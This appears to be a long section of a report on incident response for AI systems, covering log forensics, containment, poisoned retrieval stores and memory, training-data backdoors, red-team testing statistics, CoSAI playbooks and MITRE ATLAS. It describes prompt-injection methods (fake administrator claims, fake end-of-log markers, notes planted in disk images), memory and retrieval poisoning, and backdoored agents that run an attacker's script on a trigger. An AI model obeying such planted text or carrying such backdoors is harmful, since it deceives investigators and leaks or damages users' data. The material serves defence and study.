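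The same bad email from an AI system could have several causes. A colleague might have edited the system prompt, a customer might have typed a prompt injection, or the retrieval store might contain a planted document. The fault could also be in the weights, if the training data was poisoned or the provider replaced the model with a version that behaves differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the system may have produced a harmful result while working as designed, without any attack.

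The retailer can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time in an isolated copy of the system with simulated tools. If the behaviour stops when the team removes the review, retrieval is the likely route. If it continues with an older system prompt and no retrieved documents, the model becomes a more likely cause. Once the sequence of events is clear, the team can label the steps with ATLAS techniques.

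Finding the exact point of entry can be laborious even with the source code. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a research assistant that produced a report containing false information. Its logs recorded the research plan, the web pages it visited and its requests to the model. These were enough to rule out a model error or a manipulated web page, so a poisoned document was suspected, but they didn't show which function had loaded it. The source code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content, and only 377 of them could be eliminated using the logs. Checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would take hours.

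Cai and colleagues built Origin, a tool that groups parts of a program by purpose, such as retrieving stored information or assembling a prompt. An analyst can then query which calls feed a given activity. In tests on eight attacks against five applications, the analyst found the entry point every time with two or four queries. Three existing code-analysis tools confirmed the attack's route in only one of 24 attempts, even when given the correct starting point. Origin is limited to applications whose code fixes the order of steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents whose model chooses each next step, where the route is hardest to predict.

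A log can also contain every relevant record without showing how the records connect. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), Yun, Kim and colleagues asked two language models to trace values such as account numbers through 64 saved cases from a simulated bank. In these cases, an agent had cited its sources with short labels such as "in-3", and a separate table matched each label to a document. In 28 cases, an investigator needed that table to establish the source. Without the table, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still named a source in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of those guesses were correct.

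A correct guess is a poor basis for a finding that a company may have to defend to a regulator. With the table restored, Sonnet gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases. A simple matching program's output was justified in all 64 cases, with or without the table, because it gave no answer when the evidence was missing. The study by Yun and colleagues didn't test human investigators, but its results suggest that anyone designing a log should export the table with the records and use ordinary software for lookups that don't require judgement.

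### Why the same prompt may give a different answer

An investigator who reruns the suspicious prompt may get a harmless reply, because most applications let the model choose at random among several likely tokens. A parameter called temperature controls how random the choice is. Setting it to zero makes the model take the most probable token every time, but even that doesn't guarantee the same output.

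The remaining variation comes from how providers run their servers. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same request can go through different calculations depending on the batch's size. Computers round numbers at each step, so a different order of operations gives a slightly different result. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

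Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a September 2025 experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one small model, but with a throughput penalty of about 61.5%. Few providers are likely to accept that for all their traffic. A deployer also cannot recreate the original batch, because it consisted partly of other customers' requests.

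CoSAI therefore insists on preserving the raw output. If the retailer keeps only the prompt, expecting to regenerate the reply later, it may lose the only proof of what the customer saw. It also needs the exact model version, system prompt, retrieved text and settings such as temperature, because if any of them change, a rerun tests a different system.

Reruns are still useful if the investigator treats them as an experiment and measures how often the behaviour appears. If a planted review makes the assistant misbehave one time in ten, five reruns will all look normal with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the investigator can conclude very little from a handful of clean results. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Comparing many runs with the review to many without it is better still, because the difference shows how much the review contributes.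 Teams face the same difficulty later when they test a fix.

### What only the provider can see

A deployer that rents its model can investigate everything around the model, but not the model itself. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box investigators have the weights, training data and training records, so they are usually the provider's staff. Grey-box investigators, such as the retailer, have the logs, prompts, retrieval store and tool records. Black-box investigators, often regulators, see only the system's inputs and outputs unless someone with more access cooperates.

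In one hypothetical example, a financial adviser's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that runs it finds a suspicious entry in its retrieval store, but that entry alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour. The provider traces the fault to poisoned fine-tuning examples, which the firm could never have examined. An outside regulator can demonstrate the pattern but can't tell whether it comes from the model or its inputs. The organisation that first suffers the harm often can't access the evidence most likely to establish the cause.

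A provider can update or retire a model without telling its customers, so the version under investigation may no longer be the one that caused the harm. A version name in the log helps, but it only records what the provider called the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an output and the exact model, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. They say the field still needs to develop this, and they haven't yet tested their wider investigation process on a collection of real cases.

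For now, a deployer's best protection is its contract, which could require the provider to give notice of model changes, keep the old version for a set period and answer questions within a deadline during an incident. The law helps more with access to logs than with access to model weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic recording of events, and Article 19 covers keeping those logs. Neither article would let the retailer inspect a rented model's training data.

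### Logging prompts without exposing users

The prompt log is probably the most useful record in an AI investigation and one of the most intrusive. People tell assistants about their health, finances and employers, and staff paste in documents the company would never knowingly log. An attacker who steals the log gets all of this information. Cai and colleagues list privacy and the burden on the system among the reasons organisations switch off complete logging.

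The published guidance acknowledges the conflict but offers few remedies. CoSAI calls for privacy controls on prompt logs and advises teams to decide how long to keep data when designing the system. Nelson and colleagues recommend restricting incident records to authorised staff and following the organisation's retention policy. They add that the retention period should take account of possible prosecution and the cost of storage.

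More specific measures all lose some evidence:

- Short retention limits what a thief can take, but the retailer may not discover an injection for weeks. A rule that suspends deletion once staff suspect an incident would help, provided the relevant logs still exist.
- Redacting personal details protects customers, but an email address that looks like personal data may be where the attacker sent the stolen records.
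- Storing a hash in place of a document avoids a second copy of its contents. The hash can later confirm that a surviving document is the one the assistant read, but it can't bring back a deleted one.
- Saving full text for only a sample of conversations is enough to estimate error rates and will probably miss a single attack.

For an assistant that can send email or read customer records, a reasonable compromise would be to keep tool calls, versions and document identifiers for a long time, and to keep the full text for a shorter time in a separate store that few people can open. Tool calls need redaction too, since the body of an email may contain the data the company is trying to protect. The company should also tell customers what it records.

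### Planted instructions in the evidence

Security teams increasingly use language models to summarise logs. CoSAI recommends using AI to help summarise evidence, but warns that attackers can target such tools and suggests running them in isolated environments. Attackers can reach the model through the logs because they write some of the text in them. For example, when an attacker sends a request to a website, the log records the web address and browser description that the attacker supplied.

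In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how instructions inserted into logs affect GPT-4o mini when it acts as a security analyst. They added the instructions to malicious entries in synthetic logs and tested 48 combinations of attack, defence and task, each with 120 malicious entries. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions never got a malicious entry classified as benign. Falsely claiming to be a security administrator worked on 68% of entries when there were no defences. Summaries were more vulnerable. A fake end-of-log marker followed by a benign verdict corrupted 96% of them.

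The average success rate across all attacks and tasks was 26.6% without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which restricted the model to preset answers. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, so these rates may not apply to current ones, but the way its summaries failed is likely to remain relevant. When a summary failed, it usually left the attack out or played it down and rarely called it benign outright, so a responder reading only the summary would have no reason to look further.

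Teams also cannot rely on commercial filters to clean the logs first. *LogJack* (2026) used instructions hidden in cloud logs to test eight models, guardrails from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an open-source classifier. The log formatting got the instructions past all the input detection.

If an AI assistant used in an investigation has tools, a prompt injection can make it take harmful actions as well as write a misleading report. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, planted notes on disk images of the kind an examiner makes from a seized computer, then had a small open model, Gemma 4 12B, examine them. One note led the model to misidentify rhinoceroses in two photographs as triceratopses. Another made it write a file on the examiner's computer claiming that the evidence was unreliable. A third made it contact an outside web address,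 which in a real case could tip off the suspect. The model followed this third note even after identifying it as a possible attack.

Each demonstration was a single run. In wider testing, Breitinger and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often against larger models. The rhinoceros attack failed once they gave Gemma a tool for viewing the photographs, which contradicted the note. Cutting off network access would have stopped the third attack regardless of the model's output. For an investigator, the safest arrangement is an assistant with read-only access to a copy of the evidence and no internet access, with a person checking its conclusions against the original records, including the entries it left out.

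## How is an AI incident contained, removed and shown to be fixed?

To clean up a hacked server, a team typically isolates it, deletes the malware, patches the flaw that let the attacker in and restores damaged files from a clean backup. All four steps have counterparts in an AI system, but isolation works best there, because cutting an assistant off from its tools limits the damage whatever the cause. Deletion works if the attacker's text is in a document or a memory entry, but not if it has changed the model's weights. A patch for prompt injection can make attacks succeed less often without stopping them altogether. A backup is useful only if it predates the attack, which can be hard to establish for a model.

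Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise and file corruption before restoring from them. If the intruder is highly sophisticated and nobody knows everything they did, the hardware of every compromised system may need to be replaced. The nearest equivalent for a model whose integrity nobody can confirm is to stop using it and train or rent another.

### Containment by design

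CoSAI gives containment measures for each of five system designs. It tells teams to consider the business impact and avoid destroying evidence, but doesn't apply this advice to each design. The table adds the likely business impact and loss of evidence for each one.

| Design | Containment measures | Likely cost | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | Validate inputs, filter content, lower the temperature | Filters block some legitimate requests | Blocked prompts, if the filter discards them before logging |
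| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Users lose saved preferences and unfinished work | The poisoned entry and the conversation that created it |
| Retrieval system | Quarantine the data source, validate retrieved passages | Answers become incomplete or out of date | The store's earlier contents and search rankings |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check for excess privileges | Staff have to finish tasks by hand | Unsaved context and pending tool calls |
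| Agent with retrieval | Combine these measures, concentrating on the interfaces | The service may lose most of its functions | The link between a retrieved document and the action it caused |

Lowering the temperature is the least convincing of these measures. It reduces erratic output, but if a planted instruction has made the harmful reply the most probable one, a lower temperature will make the attack more reliable.

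CoSAI calls for forensic copies before containment, including the model weights and the state of the vector database. (A vector database stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the system can find passages similar to a question.) Copying a large store takes time, and the retailer whose assistant is emailing order histories to a stranger can't wait. It can start with a quick, reversible step, such as disabling the email tool. This stops the leak without changing the store, and very little evidence is lost if the application saves open sessions beforehand. The team can then copy the store and the memory before deleting anything.

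Some emergency measures apply to any design, such as prompt filters, rate limits and blocking particular users or network addresses. Blocking a user makes sense if that user typed the injected instructions. In the retailer's case, the instructions were in a product review, and the suspicious session belonged to a customer whose question happened to retrieve it. Blocking that customer would leave the review in place, where other customers' questions could still retrieve it.

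### Cleaning a retrieval store or a memory

CoSAI's remedy for a poisoned data store is to remove the bad data and rebuild the embeddings. The retailer would delete the review, every passage of it in the index, and any saved answers based on it. It should then check the reviewer's other posts. Nelson and colleagues warn that an incident may continue indefinitely on other targets if the team searches for them only superficially.

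A poisoned entry may look harmless to a human reader. CoSAI describes Poison-RAG, a research attack on recommendation systems in which the attacker changes only an item's tags, not its title or description. The playbook for this attack calls for removing the item from the index, having a person review the tags, and then rebuilding the index.

In AgentPoison, another research attack, the system retrieves the planted entries when a question contains a particular trigger. CoSAI reports that the trigger retrieved them at least 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded at least 63% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell by no more than 1%. Someone who checked the store by asking ordinary questions would probably never see the bad entries. The triggers also worked on embedding models they weren't designed for, so changing the embedding model is not a dependable fix.

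Deleting documents does not fix a fault in the retriever, the model that does the searching. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes attempts to clean backdoored retrievers. Fine-tuning on 27,500 clean examples left a large gap between the retriever's performance on normal and triggered questions, and so did pruning 30% of the weights before fine-tuning. If an attacker's documents keep ranking at the top of the results after a clean-up, the team should consider replacing the retriever.

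Memory is harder to clean because the agent writes it. In a Memory Injection Attack (MINJA), someone who can only chat with an agent gets it to store malicious reasoning, which it later retrieves when helping other users. CoSAI gives the example of a medical agent that stored false treatment reasoning under a patient's ID and used it in later answers. The playbook calls for isolating the session and sending a snapshot of the memory to analysts, who compare the suspect entries with earlier benign ones before deleting or relabelling them. If the entries have affected how the agent plans, the team resets or retrains it.

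The record of who created a bad memory entry may list only the agent. The agent may also have written later entries that rely on the bad one, and deleting the original would leave those in place. Restoring the memory to a date before the attack removes all of these entries, but also everything legitimate users have added since.

A retailer that fine-tunes its assistant on past chats should leave out those from the attack, because training on them may teach the model the behaviour that the retailer has just removed from the data store. CoSAI wants organisations to be able to track which user inputs enter their training data.

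### Poisoned training data

The most reliable way to fix a model trained on poisoned data is to retrain it without that data, which usually only the provider can do. The provider first has to find the poisoned data, and there may be very little of it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how few poisoned documents an attacker needs to make a model write gibberish after seeing a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, including its weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

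The experiments used 72 models, three for each combination of model size, data size and poison count. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest one, yet 250 documents were still enough, even though they made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

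Writing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, which slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text. That left some hope that a provider's normal training would remove the poison even if nobody noticed it.

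Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison added to make the eventual agent download and run an attacker's script. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. One trigger was a file path containing the company name "anthropic", which could easily occur in a real request at that company. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model.

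The poison was most effective when it described the behaviour in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix. Sample conversations that showed an assistant obeying the trigger were much less effective, at 3.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model. This makes the poison hard to filter out of training data, because ordinary prose has no distinctive format to search for.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses with a different trigger, a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. At the 0.1% dose, this trigger worked on 20% of prompts in the run they used for comparison. With 2,500 documents, it worked on 1.4%. The low-dose result comes from a single run, and a larger dose had a lower success rate, so it shows little more than that a small amount of poison can survive.

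Larger models don't always retain more of the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how poison planted in public discussions made models prefer one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The results may disagree because this poison created a general preference rather than a backdoor with a trigger. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

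A provider can't rely on acceptance tests to find such a backdoor. The poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiment scored within one point of clean ones on general benchmarks, and they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples when the prompt didn't contain the trigger. They would have met the performance thresholds that CoSAI recommends for restored models.

### Can a team train a backdoor away?

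Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can fine-tune the model on examples that pair the trigger with a harmless response, which researchers call unlearning. Responders usually don't know the trigger, so researchers have tried installing a second backdoor with a known trigger and then unlearning it, hoping that the original one disappears too.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this 115 times on an agent with 8 billion parameters. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the old trigger began to set off the new backdoor's action. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the survivors. When an attacker had installed up to four backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Even after successful treatment, the model's internal activity still showed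 signs that it recognised the old trigger.

The same idea failed on the compromised retrievers. *Backdoor in the Loop* reports that the defenders fully implanted and then fully removed their own backdoor, but the attacker's remained. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) supports the view that unlearning one backdoor can suppress others, but adds that an attacker could design a backdoor that differs from those defenders are likely to use. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), existing safety tuning can leave remnants of a backdoor that an attacker might reactivate.

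Huang and colleagues could measure their success because they had planted the original backdoors and knew every trigger. A company that followed the same procedure on a suspect model it had downloaded would have no way to tell whether it had worked. Replacing the model with a trustworthy one is therefore safer than repairing it. If no trustworthy replacement exists, the company should assume that the backdoor is still there and restrict what the model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend controls such as running the agent in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls restrict the agent's actions whatever prompted them, so nobody needs to know the trigger.

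### When rolling back fails

Rolling back to an earlier version is attractive because it is quick and needs no diagnosis. It works well when somebody has made a bad change, such as a careless edit to a system prompt, and the previous version is on file. It can fail for several other reasons:

- The poison may be older than the oldest snapshot. This is likely with training data, since the model may have contained the backdoor from its first release.
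- The snapshot may cover the wrong part. Restoring last month's model does nothing about a poisoned review in the retrieval store.
- The provider may have withdrawn the earlier version, and a deployer that rents the model has no copy of its own.
- The earlier version may be easier to attack, because the provider has since trained later ones to resist known injections.

Prompt injection often leaves nothing to roll back. The retailer's model, system prompt and code may all be unchanged since launch, and a rollback can't recall an email that has already been sent.

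A provider that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version for every customer at once. If it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, and the provider has no technical means of changing or deleting those copies. It can take down the download page, publish a corrected version and warn users, but it may not know who they are. Other developers may also have fine-tuned the model and released the result under a new name, possibly with the fault still in it.

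The provider of a rented model can fix it centrally, but a deployer that has downloaded a model's weights will keep running the faulty version until its own staff replace it. The deployer therefore has to manage its own recall. It needs somebody to read the publisher's warnings and an inventory of the models it runs, with a hash of each set of weights and a record of the original model it came from.

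### Why prompt injection has no complete patch

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by writing the database command in advance and passing the user's input separately, so the database treats the input as data whatever it contains. Language models have no equivalent fix, because instructions and data reach them through the same channel. Developers can train a model to prefer the system prompt, or can mark retrieved text as untrusted, but the model only learns a tendency to keep instructions and data separate, and nothing enforces the separation.

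An assistant also cannot ignore every instruction in a document. A customer might ask the retailer's assistant how to return a kettle, and the returns policy will contain instructions that the assistant is supposed to pass on. A user may also ask an assistant to follow the instructions in an email. Whether a sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, which may not be clear from the wording alone.

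CoSAI's eradication measures for this kind of fault are to update the prompts, strengthen controls and filter the output. Updating the prompts is the weakest measure, because the model may still follow the attacker's text instead. Controls outside the model can be much stronger. If the retailer restricts the email tool to the address on the customer's own account, and the order search to that customer's orders, a hidden instruction can no longer send one customer's history to a stranger, even if the model follows it. The instruction might still make the assistant give false advice about returns, because these changes don't fix the model itself.

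### How many clean tests are enough?

CoSAI tells teams to verify a fix by trying to reproduce the attack, by penetration testing and by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It doesn't specify how many attempts to make. Because a model's output varies from run to run, one failed attack is almost no evidence that the fix works, and even several hundred failed attacks don't rule out a substantial risk.

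Let *p* be the probability that one attack succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the results at the usual 95% level, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3, and therefore:

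*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a success, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but if it were above 1%, the chance of all 300 attempts failing would have been less than 5%. At a rate of 1%, a service that faces 50,000 such attempts would see 500 successful attacks.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes that rate would allow in 50,000 attempts |
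|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

A team should first set the attack success rate it can tolerate, then use that rate to calculate how many tests to run. It should also run the same attacks on an unrepaired copy of the system. If they rarely succeed there either, a clean result after the repair is weak evidence that the repair helped.

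The attempts have to differ from one another, because repeating one prompt shows only how consistently the system resists that prompt. Suppose a tester writes ten injections and runs each of them 30 times. If success depends mainly on the wording, those 300 attempts sample only ten cases. If all ten fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (from the exact formula, because the approximation is poor for so few cases).

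The calculation assumes that future attacks are random draws from the same collection as the tests, which isn't true of an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker changes the wording after each failure, keeps whatever seems to help and concentrates on the version that works. If 1% of wordings succeed, someone who tries 300 different ones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. They can then reuse it, so their success rate in practice could be close to 100%, and the figure of 500 successes in 50,000 is not an upper limit.

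Fixed tests are still useful for catching a repair that plainly hasn't worked. For a system that handles sensitive data, the team should add testers who know how the new defence works and have time to revise their attacks. It should also limit how many attempts an outsider can make, because attackers learn more slowly with fewer tries.

For a suspected backdoor, the calculation can be misleading, because 3,000 clean attempts without the trigger don't show how the model behaves with it. Even the right trigger may need many tries. At the lowest dose in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack worked on roughly 14 in 1,000 prompts, with each prompt tried 32 times. After an afternoon of testing with the correct trigger, a tester could easily have concluded that the model was clean.

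Testing can't settle whether the incident is fixed, so how the service is restored also matters. CoSAI recommends restoring it in phases, with additional monitoring and management approval at key stages. The retailer might bring back order searches first, then let the assistant draft emails for staff to send, and restore automatic sending only after some weeks without trouble. Nelson and colleagues also recommend monitoring restored systems to check that the restoration was adequate. For an AI system, this monitoring continues the test, with the advantage of including real attackers.

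### A playbook for prompt injection

One of CoSAI's six sample playbooks turns some of this advice into a sequence for handling prompt injection:

1. Software scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates.
2. If it finds nothing, the playbook ends. If it finds an injection, the next step depends on where the text came from.
3. For user input, the team suspends the session and has a person review the prompts. For web content, it re-ranks, filters or removes the retrieved document. For an agent's configuration, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
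4. The system alerts the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks across the organisation.
5. Somebody records the incident in an internal register.

Choosing the response by source is sensible because it avoids suspending an innocent customer over something in a web page. In the retailer's case, the playbook would filter out the review and leave the customer's session alone.

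The rest of the sequence is incomplete. A scan for known templates won't recognise a new wording, and the playbook then ends as if there were no incident. It has no step for preserving the retrieved document before someone removes it, although the framework's main text requires copies. For injected web content, it has no step for disabling the agent's tools, so an agent that has already read the document can keep acting on it. It also omits finding other users who received the same text, replacing any exposed keys and testing the fix. A team could use it as an outline for the first few minutes but would need to write the remaining steps.

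### What CACAO adds, and where the samples break its rules

CoSAI wrote its samples in CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations), a format for playbooks that software can read. OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, dated November 2023, specifies the format. A CACAO playbook is a structured text file that lists the steps, the commands in each step, who or what carries them out and which step comes next. The specification uses "agent" for the person or software that carries out a command, a usage unrelated to AI agents.

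A machine-readable playbook lets a security tool suspend a session within seconds. It also makes procedures easier to share, because the format has fields for version numbers, digital signatures and restrictions on who may see the file. Commands can be manual, such as an instruction to disconnect a machine, so a playbook can include human decisions. OASIS cautions that most shared playbooks will need some changes before another organisation can use them.

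Five of the six samples don't follow the format. The sixth, for detecting poisoned training data, comes much closer. The table compares the other five with the specification.

| Item | In the five samples | In CACAO 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Playbook type | "incident-response" | Eight listed types, with other values allowed if no listed one is similar |
| Step that makes a choice | "decision" | "if-condition" or "switch-condition", from a closed list |
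| Version of the format | Missing | Required |
| Action steps | A description in prose | Commands and an agent to carry them out |
| Creator | The name of a team | The identifier of a formal identity record |
| Creation time | To the second | To the millisecond |

The playbook type is the less serious of the two wrong labels. OASIS keeps an open list of playbook types, so an author may add "incident-response" unless it is too similar to an existing value. A playbook may also have several types, so the samples could have used "detection", "mitigation" and "remediation" together. The step type "decision" is invalid because the list of step types is closed. In the prompt-injection playbook, the step that checks for an injection should be an "if-condition", and the step that chooses among three sources should be a "switch-condition".

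Both labels are also missing from the lists in CoSAI's own framework, a few pages before the samples. Those lists also shorten the names of the conditional steps to "if", "while" and "switch", so a playbook that copied them would still be invalid.

Even the sixth sample has a fault, since its action steps have commands but no agent to carry them out. It also has an impact score of 60 out of 100. In CACAO, that score measures how much running the playbook might disrupt the organisation, and OASIS suggests that a purely investigative playbook could score as low as 1. The sample only scans a dataset and asks a person to review the results, so its score may reflect the impact of the attack instead.

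A program could have caught the structural errors by using Cyentific AS's *cacao json schemas*, a set of files for checking whether a playbook follows the format. The company transferred the files to OASIS, which also hosts CoSAI, in December 2023, nearly two years before the framework came out.

People can still read the samples and learn from them, but a company that loads one into its security software should expect the software to reject it. Rewriting the samples would also be worth the effort because none of the five includes instructions for what to do if a step fails or takes too long, though the format supports them. If the software can't suspend a session during an attack, the responder needs to know what to try next.

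## What does MITRE ATLAS record, and what does it leave out?

MITRE ATLAS records how attacks on AI systems usually proceed. Once a team has recognised an attack, it needs this knowledge as well as a playbook to reconstruct what the attacker did and guess what comes next. ATLAS covers attackers' methods in far more detail than SP 800-61r3 or CoSAI's framework, but a team can't use it to judge how serious an incident is, and it contains little about how to end one.

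### From a threat matrix to monthly releases

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors from industry and universities. At the time, researchers were describing attacks on machine learning in academic papers, vendors' blogs and conference talks, each with its own vocabulary, according to *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders. MITRE (2021) relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021, with a website and sixteen tactics, fourteen of them imported from ATT&CK.

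MITRE has expanded ATLAS as AI technology has changed. By late 2023, it was adding attacks on large language models. In September 2025 it added fifteen techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). It developed the agent material with the security company Zenity. Since then, the Secure AI project, whose sixteen members include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, has contributed much of the growth. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and with moving ATLAS to monthly releases.

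| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

MITRE's July 2026 release also has sixteen tactics. It has the same last-modified date as the May release, 27 May 2026, so the other totals have probably changed little if at all. Published figures differ mainly because people count different things. EC-Council, a certification body, gives 170 techniques, which is the May total including sub-techniques. ARMO, a security vendor, gives 84, which matches the November 2025 count in Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

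ATLAS had sixteen tactics in both 2021 and 2026, but the two sets differ slightly. Judging by the creation dates in the July file, MITRE replaced the imported tactics with versions written for AI, starting with ten in January 2022. The last, in October 2025, was lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to others nearby.

### What an entry contains

Every entry has an identifier. AML.T0000, for example, is Search Open Technical Databases, a technique in which an attacker reads published research to learn how an organisation uses AI. Its sub-techniques are more specific versions of it, one each for journals and conference proceedings, pre-print repositories, and technical blogs. The entry also lists the kinds of system the technique applies to and the matching ATT&CK technique, if there is one.

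A technique's identifier is safer to use in an incident record than its name, because MITRE sometimes renames techniques. For example, AI Agent Tool Invocation, which covers the misuse of an agent's tools, used to be called LLM Plugin Compromise.

A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from working, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's actions. A case study breaks one attack into steps and labels each step with a technique. MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by security teams. The 57 case studies include PromptArmor's demonstration against Slack AI, so CyberDefenders overstates when it describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems.

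Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique a maturity level:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in research or an academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These levels grade the evidence for a technique, not its difficulty or danger. Reading a company's technical blog requires only a browser, but it is rated Feasible, the lowest level. A sub-technique can also have a lower level than its parent. For example, acquiring public AI artefacts is rated Realized, but its sub-technique of acquiring datasets is rated Demonstrated.

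MITRE's website can filter the matrix by maturity, which helps a team decide what to prepare for first. Using the filter during an investigation is risky because the first company to suffer a real attack with a technique will find it listed as Demonstrated or Feasible. A responder who views only Realized techniques may therefore miss the right explanation.

### Two tactics with no ATT&CK counterpart

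Fourteen of the sixteen tactics in the July 2026 release link to a tactic in ATT&CK. The two that don't are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging.

AI Model Access covers the ways an attacker can reach a model. These range from full knowledge of its internals, through querying it by API or using a product built on it, to influencing only the physical surroundings from which it collects data, for example by holding a printed pattern in front of a camera. This tactic is more useful to a responder when few people have access to the model. Establishing that an attacker had access greatly narrows the search if only twenty employees can query the model, but not if the model runs a shop's help-desk assistant, whose chat window anyone can open.

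AI Attack Staging covers preparation aimed at a particular model, such as training a substitute for it, poisoning it or crafting inputs it will mishandle. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes it hard to prevent. Work done on the attacker's own computers is also hard to investigate because it leaves nothing in the victim's logs.

A 2020 exercise by Microsoft's red team, retold by CyberDefenders, shows how the two fit together. The target was an internal model that allocated cloud resources automatically. The team queried its API until they could build a working copy, searched for inputs the copy got wrong, and used those inputs to make the real model approve resources it should have refused. The queries were AI Model Access and the work on the copy was AI Attack Staging. Only the queries and the final inputs touched the production model, so a responder who found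 those inputs in the logs would want to search earlier entries, perhaps weeks back, for an unusual run of queries from the same source.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people connect to their files, passwords and messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can act without continuous human supervision, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills, which other people publish. The *OpenClaw Investigation* (MITRE, 2026) analysed four cases and was published in February 2026, six days after the most recent one.

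| Case | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed control interfaces, 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces were open to the internet | Credentials for connected services, then full control of the container |
| Poisoned skill, 26 January | A skill in a public registry contained a hidden malicious prompt | The skill's publisher could run code on the user's system |
| One-click takeover, 1 February | The user clicks a link to a crafted web page | Commands run on the user's computer, outside the agent's sandbox |
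| Remote control, 3 February | The agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions | The attacker can keep sending the agent new commands |

Security researchers found or demonstrated all four. MITRE calls them incidents, but in NIST's terms most only revealed vulnerabilities. The exposed interfaces come closest to an incident because the researcher reached working credentials. The poisoned skill was a proof of concept, but after the researchers exploited weaknesses in an API to make it look trustworthy, its download count passed 4,000 within an hour.

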